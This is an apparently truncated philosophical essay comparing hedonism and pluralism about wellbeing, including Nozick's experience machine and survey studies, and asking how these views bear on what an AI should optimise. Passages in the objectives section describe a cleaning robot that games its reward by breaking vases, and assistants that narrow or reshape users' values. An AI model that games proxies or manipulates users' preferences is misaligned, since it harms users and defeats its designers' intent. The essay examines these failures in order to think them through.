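# Hedonism, pluralism about wellbeing, and whether tolerance for suffering should limit what an AI optimises

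## What wellbeing means and what changes when an AI optimises it

Hedonism is the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how well a person's life goes for them. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood, 2015) begins with the dispute in Plato's *Philebus*, where Philebus holds that pleasure is the good and Socrates holds that knowledge is. Pluralists say both are good for people, and usually other things too, such as friendship and achievement.

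Hedonism and pluralism can give different advice about whether an AI should relieve someone's grief. Suppose a woman's husband has died, and an AI can either make her content or leave her grief and her attachment to him alone. If it makes her content, she will stop hurting within a day, but she will also stop missing him, because the pain and the attachment are inseparable. Suppose also that the contentment would last and that neither choice would make anyone else worse off. To decide which is better for her, a hedonist only needs to compare how the two futures would feel, while a pluralist must also consider what the attachment is worth to her life. The pluralist might still choose the relief.

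### What is good for a person

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses two examples to distinguish it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but whether it was good for the giver is an open question. Wellbeing can also be negative, since a life of permanent agony may be worse for the person living it than no life at all.

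"For its own sake" separates intrinsic value from instrumental value. Money is instrumentally good because of what it buys, while almost everyone thinks enjoyment is good without any further reason. Heathwood adds that a good life is intrinsically good for whoever lives it, but is good because of things within it. He calls the things that ultimately explain why the life is good "basic", and theories of wellbeing differ over what these are. Nobody disputes that many different things are useful. A hedonist can agree that friendship is among the most valuable things a person can have, meaning that few things are so reliable a source of enjoyment.

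Most writers sort theories of wellbeing into the three families that Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure here includes any experience that feels good, such as the satisfaction of solving a problem or helping a friend. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants. On the standard version, she need not feel satisfied or even find out. If a widow wants her husband's last book to appear, her life goes better when it does, even if she never hears about it. Some desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. James Griffin's list, for instance, has accomplishment, autonomy,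 understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. The sorting is rough, and Clark complains in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being* that it leaves out theories on which wellbeing is a well-founded satisfaction with one's life, and that the objective list family is an "everything else bin".

Pluralism overlaps with that last family but is not the same thing. A theory is objective if it allows that something can be good for a person who has no favourable attitude to it, and pluralist if it has more than one basic good. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, treats hedonism as a list with a single item, since hedonists count pleasure as good even for an ascetic who wants none of it. Lin (2016), in *The Subjective List Theory of Well-Being*, describes theories with several basic goods, each of which involves the person's own favourable attitudes,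 so a pluralist theory can be based on desires.

The ordinary desire theory is harder to classify, because people want many things and this makes it look pluralist. Heathwood would have us ask what makes each of those things good. If the answer is always that the person wants it, the theory has one basic good, however many things she wants. A full pluralist says that friendship is good for her because it is friendship, and knowledge because it is knowledge. This difference is easy to miss until something changes what she wants. If a widow stops wanting her attachment and then loses it, she loses nothing on the simplest desire theory, which counts only the desires she has at the time, but she does lose something good for her on a list that includes deep personal relations.

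Two other doctrines are also called hedonism. Psychological hedonism is the view that people are always motivated by what they think will bring them the most pleasure and the least pain. Even if that is false, because soldiers sometimes die for their comrades' sake, pleasure could still be the only thing that is good for anyone. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that everyone ought to produce the greatest total of pleasure over pain, counting each person's equally. It combines hedonism about wellbeing with a duty to maximise, and a hedonist about wellbeing may reject that duty. She may think that the widow would be better off content but that nobody has the right to make her so.

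### Objectives and constraints

An AI optimises when it searches its available plans for the one that scores highest on some measure, called the objective. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) takes reinforcement learning as his main example. In this method, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Gabriel calls the resulting systems "very powerful optimisers". The designers choose what earns the reward, and if they leave out something they care about, the system will tend to sacrifice it whenever doing so raises the score.

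A constraint removes plans from the search, however well they would score. Suppose W(x) is the wellbeing that a plan x would produce and h(x) is the amount of some harm it would do. An AI with a bare objective chooses the x with the highest W(x). Adding a constraint limits that choice to plans where h(x) is no more than some limit c.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, retell a case from a 2016 article on AI safety, in which a household robot gets more reward for cleaning faster and breaks valuable objects in its hurry. Suppose its designers give it one point for every minute saved and deduct five for every broken vase. The robot will break a vase to save six minutes. If they raise the penalty to fifty, it will still break one to save fifty-one. A constraint against breaking vases would rule this out however many minutes the robot could save.

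Many moral theories treat rights in this second way, and Gabriel uses Robert Nozick's term for them, "side-constraints". He suspects it may be difficult to guarantee respect for rights in systems that learn and decide mainly by optimising. The most promising method he identified in 2020 required designers to specify the constraints completely in advance, and the trained systems tended to satisfy them only approximately.

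### From a theory to a plan of action

A theory of wellbeing does not by itself imply that anyone should do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and also accept a strict liberal ban on interfering in their lives. Fletcher makes the same point about list theories, noting that others may not be entitled to impose something on you even if it is good for you. According to Clark, to get from what is best for someone to what anybody should do, we also need an account of any other values at stake and a theory of how right action depends on good outcomes. Act utilitarianism supplies both, since it counts wellbeing as the only intrinsic value and the right act as the one that can be expected to produce the most of it.

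A designer who gives a capable system the sole objective of maximising wellbeing has also supplied both, perhaps without noticing. The system then uses the definition of wellbeing to choose between plans, so the definition is no longer just an opinion that people can differ over while they get on with their lives. Designers can choose a different objective. Gabriel considers six things that an AI might align with (instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, wellbeing and values), and he prefers values, partly because they leave room for justice and rights. But he also expects that systems built to maximise reward will be easier to align with moral theories that are also about maximising something.

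The disagreement between the theories is hard to see in everyday life. People mostly want the things on the lists and are mostly happier when they get them, so seeing your friends and doing work you care about are good for you according to all three families of theory. The theories conflict when someone can produce one of these goods without the rest. Philosophers have had to imagine such cases. The best known is the experience machine, which gives you any experience you like while you float in a tank. An AI that could end the widow's grief and leave the rest of her life in good order would make such a case real.

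No instrument measures pleasure directly, so a designer has to choose a proxy, and Gabriel warns that optimising a proxy that is almost right can be disastrous by the standard it stands for. One measure that Gabriel and colleagues describe, the U-index, tracks the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. Its proponents reason that most practical interventions aim to reduce misery anyway, and the index may be sensible for judging a public health programme. But if designers scored an AI assistant on the U-index alone, every hour a user spent mourning would worsen the score, and the attachment behind the grief would not count.

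### Three places where hedonic collapse can occur

Hedonic collapse is a change after which people, or the systems acting for them, pursue nothing for its own sake except pleasure and freedom from pain. The phrase is not an established technical term. It leaves open whether the change is a loss, and a hedonist may well think that nothing of value has gone. Accepting hedonism as a theory does not necessarily lead to collapse, because a philosopher can be convinced that only pleasure is good for people and still love her children without thinking about how it feels.

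It can occur in a person's values. The widow starts out caring about her husband and ends up caring only about feeling well, even if nobody planned this. Gabriel and colleagues think there is a real risk that repeated interaction with assistants will shape what users want. They add that it may become hard to tell a user whose life has improved from one who has adapted to the system, and that such adaptation can distort the designers' original measures of wellbeing. If the widow has learned to want only what the assistant is good at providing, she will report high satisfaction whether or not her life has improved.

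Collapse can also occur in an AI's objective, before the system has affected anyone. Its designers may write a score that counts only pleasure and pain, or training may leave the system with one. The people affected may all still value friendship and truth for their own sake, but the system plans as if these were only means to good feeling, to be maintained while they produce it and replaced when something else produces more.

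The collapse can also occur in the world itself, when everyone with influence over events pursues only pleasure and freedom from pain. Research then continues only where the researchers or the public enjoy it, and friendships last only as long as they are pleasant.

Any of these can happen without the others. A system with a collapsed objective may be too weak or too tightly constrained to change much around it. People might on their own give up every aim but pleasure, even while the AI that serves them has a pluralist objective that includes respect for their choices. A remedy for one problem may therefore not fix another. Correcting an objective does not help a person whose values have already narrowed, and a rule against tampering with people's values will not stop a system from dismantling the things they value.

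### Two meanings of tolerance for suffering

Tolerance for suffering can mean the suffering that people knowingly accept for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has two examples that look alike but differ. A patient at the dentist weighs pain now against pain later. Someone who could achieve something significant by enduring considerable discomfort for several years may ask whether the project is worth it in terms of their own wellbeing. The patient accepts some suffering to avoid more, which a hedonist can easily describe. The person with the project may be trading comfort for achievement, or may simply expect to enjoy having done it, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. A widow who turned down the contentment would raise the same difficulty.

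Tolerance for suffering can also mean a limit on how much suffering, or how intense, an AI's plans may cause or allow. Somebody has to set that limit. Surveys can measure what people accept, but they can't by themselves determine where the limit should be. This is partly because someone who takes up a hard project accepts her own discomfort for a purpose she has in mind, while an AI's plans may bring suffering to people who have accepted none. A mountaineer who puts up with a great deal of discomfort could therefore consistently want a strict limit for the AI.

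But an AI whose limit on suffering was zero would have to take away the widow's grief, even if she had asked to keep it, because leaving the grief alone is a way of allowing it.

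## Hedonism: only pleasure and pain count

A hedonist would not set an AI's limit on suffering at zero either, because some pains, like the dental patient's, save people from worse ones, and others lead to pleasure that outweighs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes such a pain as bad in itself but good for what it brings. Hedonists think we can determine whether it was worth having by comparing the total pleasure and pain in a life with it and without it.

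### Adding up a life

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, began *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by declaring that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". He measured a pleasure chiefly by its intensity and its duration, and the standard formula for hedonism keeps those two quantities. Let h(t) stand for how good a person's experience feels at time t, with positive values for pleasure, negative values for pain and zero for experience that is neither. Her lifetime wellbeing, W, is then the total of h(t) from the beginning of her life to the end:

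W = ∫ h(t) dt

When a feeling stays steady for a while, this just means multiplying its intensity by its duration and adding the result to the rest.

Suppose a walker has seven free hours. If she stays at home, she will be mildly content, at +1 an hour, for a total of 7. If she climbs a mountain in the rain, she will have three miserable hours at −2 each, then four hours at +4 each in a warm hut with her friends. The total is −6 + 16 = 10, so the hedonist tells her to climb. If the hours in the hut were only +3 each, the total would fall to 6, and the hedonist would tell her to stay at home.

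The misery counts against the climb in both cases. If a cable car would bring her to the hut just as cheerful, the hedonist has no reason to recommend walking. Someone who thinks the climb is worth something as an achievement might still recommend it. A hedonist can therefore accept a great deal of suffering for the sake of pleasure, but only if there is no less painful way to get the same pleasure.

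The numbers need a zero point and a unit. Roger Crisp (2003), in a workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, suggests comparing an experience with having no experience. His unit would be a minute of experience that a person prefers, with some fixed strength, to no experience. In principle, this would let us compare different people as well as different moments, though we would depend on people's reports of their preferences.

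Some hedonists deny that wellbeing is the sum of pleasure minus pain. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) defines hedonism more loosely, as the claim that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must have been equally well off. This leaves open how pleasures and pains combine, and Bramble doubts that more of the same pleasure always adds to wellbeing. He also holds that only wellbeing over a whole life is worth promoting for someone's sake, whereas the sum derives a life's value from its moments. In *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, Bradley objects to Bramble's later work on the grounds that accepting it would mean we could no longer say that a life started badly and got better.

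### Two accounts of pleasure

Hedonists count every experience that feels good as a pleasure, which makes it hard to say what pleasures have in common. Moen's examples in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* include having a massage, scoring a goal, listening to Rachmaninoff and being in love. Feldman (1997) concludes in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* that there is no single feeling of pleasure, because people rightly use the word for very different feelings.

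On the felt-quality account, an experience is pleasant because of what it is like to have it, while on the attitude account it is pleasant because the person having it likes it or wants it to be happening. The attitude account easily accommodates the variety of pleasant experiences, since someone can like two experiences that feel nothing like each other. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who wrote *The Methods of Ethics*, defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it at least implicitly apprehends as desirable, and Moen knows of no earlier version of this approach. Crisp defended the attitude account in a 2003 draft but had switched to the felt-quality account by the time he published the paper (Crisp 2006).

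Moen defends it too, by treating pleasantness as a dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds vary in volume. A bell and a car horn sound different, but we can still say which is louder. In his draft, Crisp had objected that we can hear the loudness in both sounds, whereas we find no common pleasantness when we examine our experiences. Bramble answers that we miss a great deal when we introspect. He borrows a case from Daniel Haybron, in which someone has lived with a whining refrigerator for so long that she no longer notices it. When the compressor stops, she realises how unpleasant the noise had been. The case is convincing evidence that someone can miss one noise, but much weaker evidence that we could all miss something present in every pleasure anyone has ever had.

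The attitude account has trouble explaining why we want things. Someone who wants pancakes will say she wants them because they taste good. Moen argues that if their tasting good consists in her wanting the taste, she has only said that she wants them because she wants them. Brax (2009), in *Hedonism as the Explanation of Value*, tries to combine the two accounts by holding that pleasure is a felt quality, namely a feeling of liking.

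Anyone who set out to make people's lives more pleasant would have to decide whether pleasure is a felt quality or an attitude. If it is a felt quality, people can be wrong about how much of it they have, so an AI could not settle the question by asking them. If it is an attitude, the AI could improve someone's life by making her like a sensation she already has, without changing the sensation. Bramble rejects the attitude account for roughly this reason, since it would allow a person's wellbeing to change without any change in how her experience feels.

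### Why nothing else would count

Bramble's main argument for hedonism starts from what he calls the experience requirement: something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. On this view, a widow gains nothing when her husband's last book comes out without her knowledge, however much she wanted it to.

Many people find it obvious that nothing can benefit someone without affecting her experiences, but many others do not, so Bramble gives an argument for it. If fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could benefit her just as well after her death, since death takes away only her experiences. But nothing benefits the dead. Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and Nick Drake had enormous success after they died, and we do not think their lives were fortunate after all. So fame cannot benefit anyone without affecting her experiences,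 and the same goes for success or getting what you want. Bramble admits this is not decisive, because posthumous benefits might be real but slight, though he cannot think of a reason they would always be slight.

The experience requirement alone does not establish hedonism. A pluralist might say that fame is good for a person, but only when it comes with pleasure. Bramble replies that if she lost the fame without noticing and the pleasure continued, this view would imply that the loss harmed her even though her experience had not changed. But he assumes that experiences benefit or harm us only by being pleasant or painful. Someone could accept the requirement and still think that the experience of understanding a proof is good for her apart from her enjoyment of it. I suspect that many pluralists would adopt this position if Bramble convinced them about van Gogh, and nothing in his argument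 rules it out.

Moen (2016), in *An Argument for Hedonism*, doesn't rely on the requirement. He argues that pleasure is good in itself, that pain is bad in itself, and that nothing else is good or bad in itself. Most pluralists already accept that pleasure is good for people in itself, as Pummer (2017) points out, so the disagreement is about everything else on their lists. Moen holds that these other things are good because of the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. In his thesis, *Because It Feels Good* (2012), he challenges pluralists to explain why knowledge, freedom and virtue appear on the same lists when they seem to have little in common. A hedonist can explain this by the fact that all of them tend to lead to pleasure. Pluralists can reply that people enjoy knowledge and freedom because they can see that these are worth having.

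Crisp tests objective-list theories by imagining a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, has all the virtues and runs her own life, but feels neither pleasure nor suffering. He doubts that this life is worth anything to her. The case counts against the view that achievement alone is enough to make a life good. It counts less against pluralists who think that achievement makes an enjoyable life better, because they can agree that her life lacks something essential.

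Hedonism also gives one scale for comparing lives. Moen points out that we already rank ordinary experiences this way. The first four slices of bread may be pleasant, the next two neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and any past the seventh painful. A pluralist comparing a life rich in friendship with one rich in knowledge has to decide how much friendship is worth how much knowledge, and may conclude there is no answer, whereas a hedonist thinks there is always an answer, even if nobody can measure it.

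People who aim at pleasure often end up with less of it than they would otherwise have had, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism. Sidgwick noticed that artists get intense pleasures from their work, but that "in order to get them, one must forget them". The artist has to be absorbed in the work itself. Hedonism therefore doesn't imply that people should spend their time thinking about pleasure. Dietz (2021) traces the paradox to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, and explains that it is a surprising observation rather than a contradiction.

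Crisp uses the paradox of hedonism to explain why people care about truth and achievement for their own sake, since doing so may be the best way to have a pleasant life. An AI that accepted hedonism would then often have good reason not to interfere with people's other aims, at least while those aims remained the best source of pleasure.

### Base and malicious pleasures

John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most famous successor, knew that critics called hedonism a doctrine "worthy only of swine". Feldman later illustrated the charge with Porky, a man who spends many years in a pigsty happily having sex with the pigs. Porky has no human friends and knows nothing of interest, but he is never injured, lonely or bored. If his pleasures are great enough and last long enough, hedonism implies that his life is better than an ordinary human one.

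Heathwood accepts that Porky is well off and tries to explain why we resist the idea. He suggests that Porky's life lacks dignity, virtue and achievement, and that we mistake these defects for a lack of wellbeing. Bramble finds this too implausible to accept. He argues that bodily pleasures are easy to notice without being especially pleasant. They come on suddenly and have a definite place in the body, so there is probably little more to them than we notice. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through the whole of experience and keep our attention on other things, so there may be much more to them than we notice. This is possible, but only Bramble's general points about attention support it, and the evidence that we misjudge our pleasures does not show whether we overestimate or underestimate them.

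Bramble adds that Porky's pleasures are all alike, and that a pleasure that brings nothing new adds nothing in itself to the value of a life. Heathwood objected in correspondence that Porky could move between farms, try other animals and take drugs. Bramble answered that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same few pleasures. He also accepts that if a woman's enjoyment of her morning coffee is identical every day, then after the first cup it is good for her only as a means, by waking her up or keeping her going until something new comes along.

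Bramble's theory treats pain in the same way. In its final version, one person does worse than another only by feeling a kind of pain that the other did not, or the same kind to a higher degree, so thirty years of identical migraines are no worse in themselves than a single migraine. Bramble could reply that the later migraines leave less room for new pleasures. But most people who have had more than one would say that the later ones were also bad because they hurt, and I think this is harder to deny than it is to accept that Porky is doing well.

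Pleasure in cruelty raises a different problem. If a man enjoys watching a stranger suffer, simple versions of hedonism imply that the enjoyment is good for him. *Hedonic Value* (Rachels 1998) defends the view that pleasures keep their value even when people do not deserve them or take them in bad things. Hedonists can reply that what is good for the man may be morally terrible, and that the stranger's pain counts fully in the stranger's life. They can add that we are angry partly because the man benefited, which makes little sense if his enjoyment was worth nothing to him. The case of a large crowd who each slightly enjoy one person's humiliation remains a problem for hedonistic utilitarians, but not for hedonists about wellbeing in general.

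### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp's own example shows the problem with the sum more clearly, because nobody in it does anything disgusting. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will let it live for as long as you like.

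Suppose Haydn's 77-year life averages +10 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's averages +0.01. Haydn's total is 770, which the oyster matches after 77,000 years. Different numbers would change how long this takes, but as long as the oyster's pleasure is above zero and does not fade, a long enough oyster life will have the higher total and so count as the better life.

Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To find out which of two pleasures is higher, he would ask people who have experienced both. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, then it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. On this view, an oyster's mild pleasure would not outweigh a human's higher pleasures, however long the oyster lived. The view also makes Mill more tolerant of suffering than Bentham, because his judges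 would accept much discontent to keep their higher pleasures.

The usual objection is that Mill has to explain what makes the higher pleasures better. If they are better because they are more pleasant, then the difference is only one of quantity, and enough of the oyster's pleasure will outweigh them. If they are better because they are nobler, then nobility is good for people and he is no longer a hedonist. *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value* (Fletcher 2008) defends Mill against the version of this objection that G. E. Moore made famous.

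Crisp tries to defend Mill by looking at what people say about their pleasures. A woman who has drunk an ice-cold lemonade and read *Pride and Prejudice* may say that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing the novel, citing its wit and beautiful sentences. Crisp thinks these qualities explain why she enjoys the book so much, but that it is good for her only because she enjoys it.

This may keep Mill a hedonist, but he has to give up the formula. If each glass of lemonade is worth some fixed positive amount, then enough glasses will be worth more than any novel. To deny this, a hedonist has to stop adding, or let the later glasses count for less and less. She then loses much of the advantage of having one scale, because she cannot trade some pleasures off against others at any exchange rate. Moen keeps the scale and holds that a large enough amount of one value can outweigh a small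 amount of any other.

Crisp also considers an angel who offers to change your desires so that you would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's, both now and throughout your life as an oyster. On the attitude account he held in 2003, this change would make the oyster's life much more enjoyable, and he concludes that hedonists must accept that it would be better for you. He suggests that the conclusion repels us because we judge it by our current preferences, and because we think creativity is valuable whether or not anyone enjoys it. The first explanation seems right to me, but it is an equally good reason to refuse the angel's offer, and Crisp does not say why we should judge by the preferences you would have afterwards.

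### Wanting and liking

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes into the brains of rats and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrodes were in certain places, the rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and in Olds's later experiments they pressed it thousands of times an hour. Olds called these places "pleasure centers". The psychiatrist Robert Heath, in New Orleans, gave patients a button that stimulated their own brains. In 1972 he reported that one of them, known as B-19, had pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and had protested when the researchers took it away.

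Pressing the lever shows only that the animals wanted the current, not that it gave them pleasure. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes wanting, which makes an animal pursue a reward, from liking, which is the pleasure it gets when the reward arrives. He measures liking by facial expression, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

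Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats stopped eating after researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward areas. The rats would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar was put on their tongues, so liking can survive the loss of wanting. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found that wanting can also increase without liking. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, made some rats eat eagerly, but these rats didn't show more liking for the taste, and if anything they showed more distaste.

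This is awkward for the view that pleasure is just a matter of wanting, though perhaps not for the best version of the attitude account, Heathwood's, on which a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it desires it for its own sake while it is occurring. A rat that presses the lever again may want only the next burst of current, not the one it is getting. For a hedonist, the rat's wellbeing depends on how the current feels, and counting the presses will not reveal that. An AI that judged its success by how often people came back to it would have the same problem.

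B-19 did report feelings of pleasure, so his case is less clear than that of the rats. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose doctors had given her an electrode to treat chronic pain. It produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, until she had an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. The sensations came with anxiety and great thirst. Her days may well have felt worse than those of someone who had never touched the dial, and if so, a hedonist would say she was worse off.

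## Pluralism: several things are good for a person

Suppose the woman's electrode had given her pleasure without anxiety or thirst. A hedonist would have to say that she was doing very well. A pluralist would agree that the pleasure was good for her, but would add that losing her family was bad for her even if she never noticed.

### The experience machine

The best-known case for pluralism is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined neuropsychologists who could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You would choose your experiences two years at a time from a large library, and once inside you would believe everything was really happening. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

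Nozick expected readers to refuse. He thought we want to do things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. The tank also limits us to a world that people have made. He then imagined two more machines to address these objections. A transformation machine could make you brave and kind before you plugged in, and a result machine could bring about whatever you would have achieved. But he thought something would still be missing, and he was most disturbed by all these machines' "living of our lives for us".

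In 1989 Nozick added a case that involves no technology. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but his friends only pretend to admire his work, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few of us would want this life for our children, however pleasant it felt. Nozick points out that the man wants his children's love, not just the pleasure of thinking he has it. He enjoys the thought because he believes it is true.

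Nozick's original argument infers what is good for people from what they would choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this is not a valid deduction, since most people might care about something that has no value. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which the value of reality explains why nearly everyone cares about it. A hedonist can defeat that inference by finding a better explanation of why people refuse to enter the machine.

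Crisp, although he is a hedonist, devised a version that does not depend on anyone's choice. Life A is pleasant and freely chosen, and includes writing a great novel, making scientific discoveries and loving other people. Life B feels exactly the same from beginning to end, but the person living it spends all of it in an experience machine. The argument then runs:

1. If hedonism is true, two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the people living them.
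2. Life A and life B feel exactly the same.
3. Life A is better for the person living it than life B.
4. Therefore hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, so a hedonist has to reject the third premise. Lin recommends using the experience machine this way because the two lives differ only in how they relate to reality, so only that difference could make one better than the other.

To reach pluralism, we also have to accept that pleasure is good in itself, which most people do. If one of two equally real lives is more pleasant, it seems better for that reason. A desire theorist can resist pluralism by holding that the only basic good is the satisfaction of desires, so pleasure and reality matter only because people want them. She can say that the person in life B wants real friends and doesn't have them. Nozick thought the reverse, that we want a connection to reality because it matters,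 and that it would matter even if we didn't want it.

### Testing why people refuse

Hedonists have offered several other explanations for people's reluctance to plug in, including status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that we could test for this bias by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

Felipe De Brigard ran this test and published the results in 2010. His participants read that they had been connected to a machine by mistake and that their lives so far had been a computer program. They could stay connected, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real lives. According to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), 24 students read each version of the story. Only three of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison wanted to leave, compared with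 half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives.

We learn little from the prison result, since a pluralist can also prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison. The Monaco result is harder for both sides to explain. If people cared above all about reality, or about pleasure, we would expect most of them to leave for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that they were attached to the life they knew, and his *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) also mentions aversion to risk. But Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the reversal only changes the direction of the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. The philosopher Basil Smith doubted that it was a bias at all. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, explains Smith's reasoning that people who leave the machine lose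 the people and places they know, and that it is rational to hold on to things you value.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. He surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own scenario, 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. Another group read about a stranger named Boris, who had spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. The students had to ignore the effects on his family and friends and say what would be best for Boris himself. Of the 77 who answered, 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

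Weijers used two intermediate scenarios to divide up the difference of about 40 percentage points between the groups. Rewording the scenario to remove distractions, while still asking people about their own lives, accounted for 16 points. Asking about a stranger accounted for another 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality accounted for the last 12. The even split is the most direct test of people's preference for what is familiar, and its effect is modest, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce that preference.

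Another hedonist explanation is that people do not trust the machine. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons that broke the rules of the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people accepted the machine, 53 per cent accepted a pill that gave pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent accepted a pill that improved their overall functioning.

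Some of that increase probably comes from replacing electrodes with something familiar. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the experience pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it still has her real friends and her real work, so a pluralist has much less reason to refuse it. Pluralism therefore predicts the same increase, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much of it came from trust.

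Weijers later ran a cleaner version of Nozick's scenario online, and 42 per cent of 140 Americans said that accepting the machine was the best thing they could do for themselves. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, the figure was 68 per cent. He took this to show that reality loses about half its value without existing relationships. A pluralist who counts friendship as a good can welcome this result, because those who stayed outside would have lost their friends anyway, but a hedonist can say that life outside would also have become less pleasant.

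Rowland had a more basic objection to the Boris experiment. Life in the machine was far more enjoyable than life outside, so the students who chose it may have thought reality was good for Boris but outweighed by the extra pleasure. To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 people recruited online, 73 of whom said Boris should choose the real life.

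Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) name a more serious difficulty in *Freebie Problem*. If two lives are equally pleasant and one of them is also real, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should take the real one, because they lose no pleasure by doing so. Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight, but this could be very small. Experiments in which people must choose between pleasure and reality measure the weight better, but choosing the machine in those experiments is no evidence that someone is a hedonist.

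Hedonists can also say that we have mistaken a useful habit for a value. If caring about truth for its own sake usually makes life more pleasant, as Crisp suggested, we may go on caring about it even when we imagine a case where it brings no benefit. Matthew Silverstein has defended a version of this reply, on which pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. The reply accepts that people sincerely prefer reality, so none of these experiments tests it. A pluralist can answer that the same doubt applies to pleasure, since we presumably evolved to enjoy what helped our ancestors survive. The hedonist then has to say that we know pleasure is good by feeling it, independently of habit or evolution. Much of the dispute depends on whether that is true, which surveys cannot settle.

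Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we prefer life A for moral reasons, because its novel and discoveries help other people. This objection works well against Crisp's example but less well against the deceived man, who may do as much for others as he would if they loved him. It applies more strongly to Kelly Inglis's 2021 experiment. She asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent agreed that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. The result comes close to measuring opinion on hedonic collapse, but the question covers what is right for the world as well as what is good for each person in it.

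### Scoring a life

If several things are good for people, we need some way to combine them. The simplest is a weighted sum. Let p be the pleasure in a life minus the pain, and let k be the amount of non-hedonic goods such as friendship and knowledge:

W = a·p + b·k

The weights a and b set how much a unit of each is worth. Suppose both are 1 in the case of the widow whose grief an AI could remove. If the AI makes her content, her future has p = 10 and k = 2, for a total of 12. If it leaves her alone, her future has p = 4 and k = 7, for a total of 11. The weighted sum therefore favours making her content. This would still be a pluralist's verdict, because the sum includes the value of her attachment, even though the gain in p outweighs the loss in k.

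Other rules do not let one good fully replace another. If we multiply p by k, making her content scores 20 and leaving her alone scores 28. The difference between the two rules grows as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose it could raise p to 100 by reducing k to zero. The weighted sum would be 100, the best result so far, while the product would be zero. A pluralist who uses a weighted sum must therefore accept hedonic collapse if it is pleasant enough. But multiplying is only an illustration, and it fails when pain exceeds pleasure, because more friendship would then lower the score.

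Nozick questions whether we can judge even the happiness in a life by adding up its moments. If happiness rises steadily from 1 to 9 in one life and falls steadily from 9 to 1 in another of the same length, the totals are equal, but most of us would prefer the life that gets better. Nozick thinks we would give up some happiness to have it. A hedonist could agree by counting the order of pleasures as well as their amount, but she would then have to stop judging lives by the sum alone.

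### Lopsided lives

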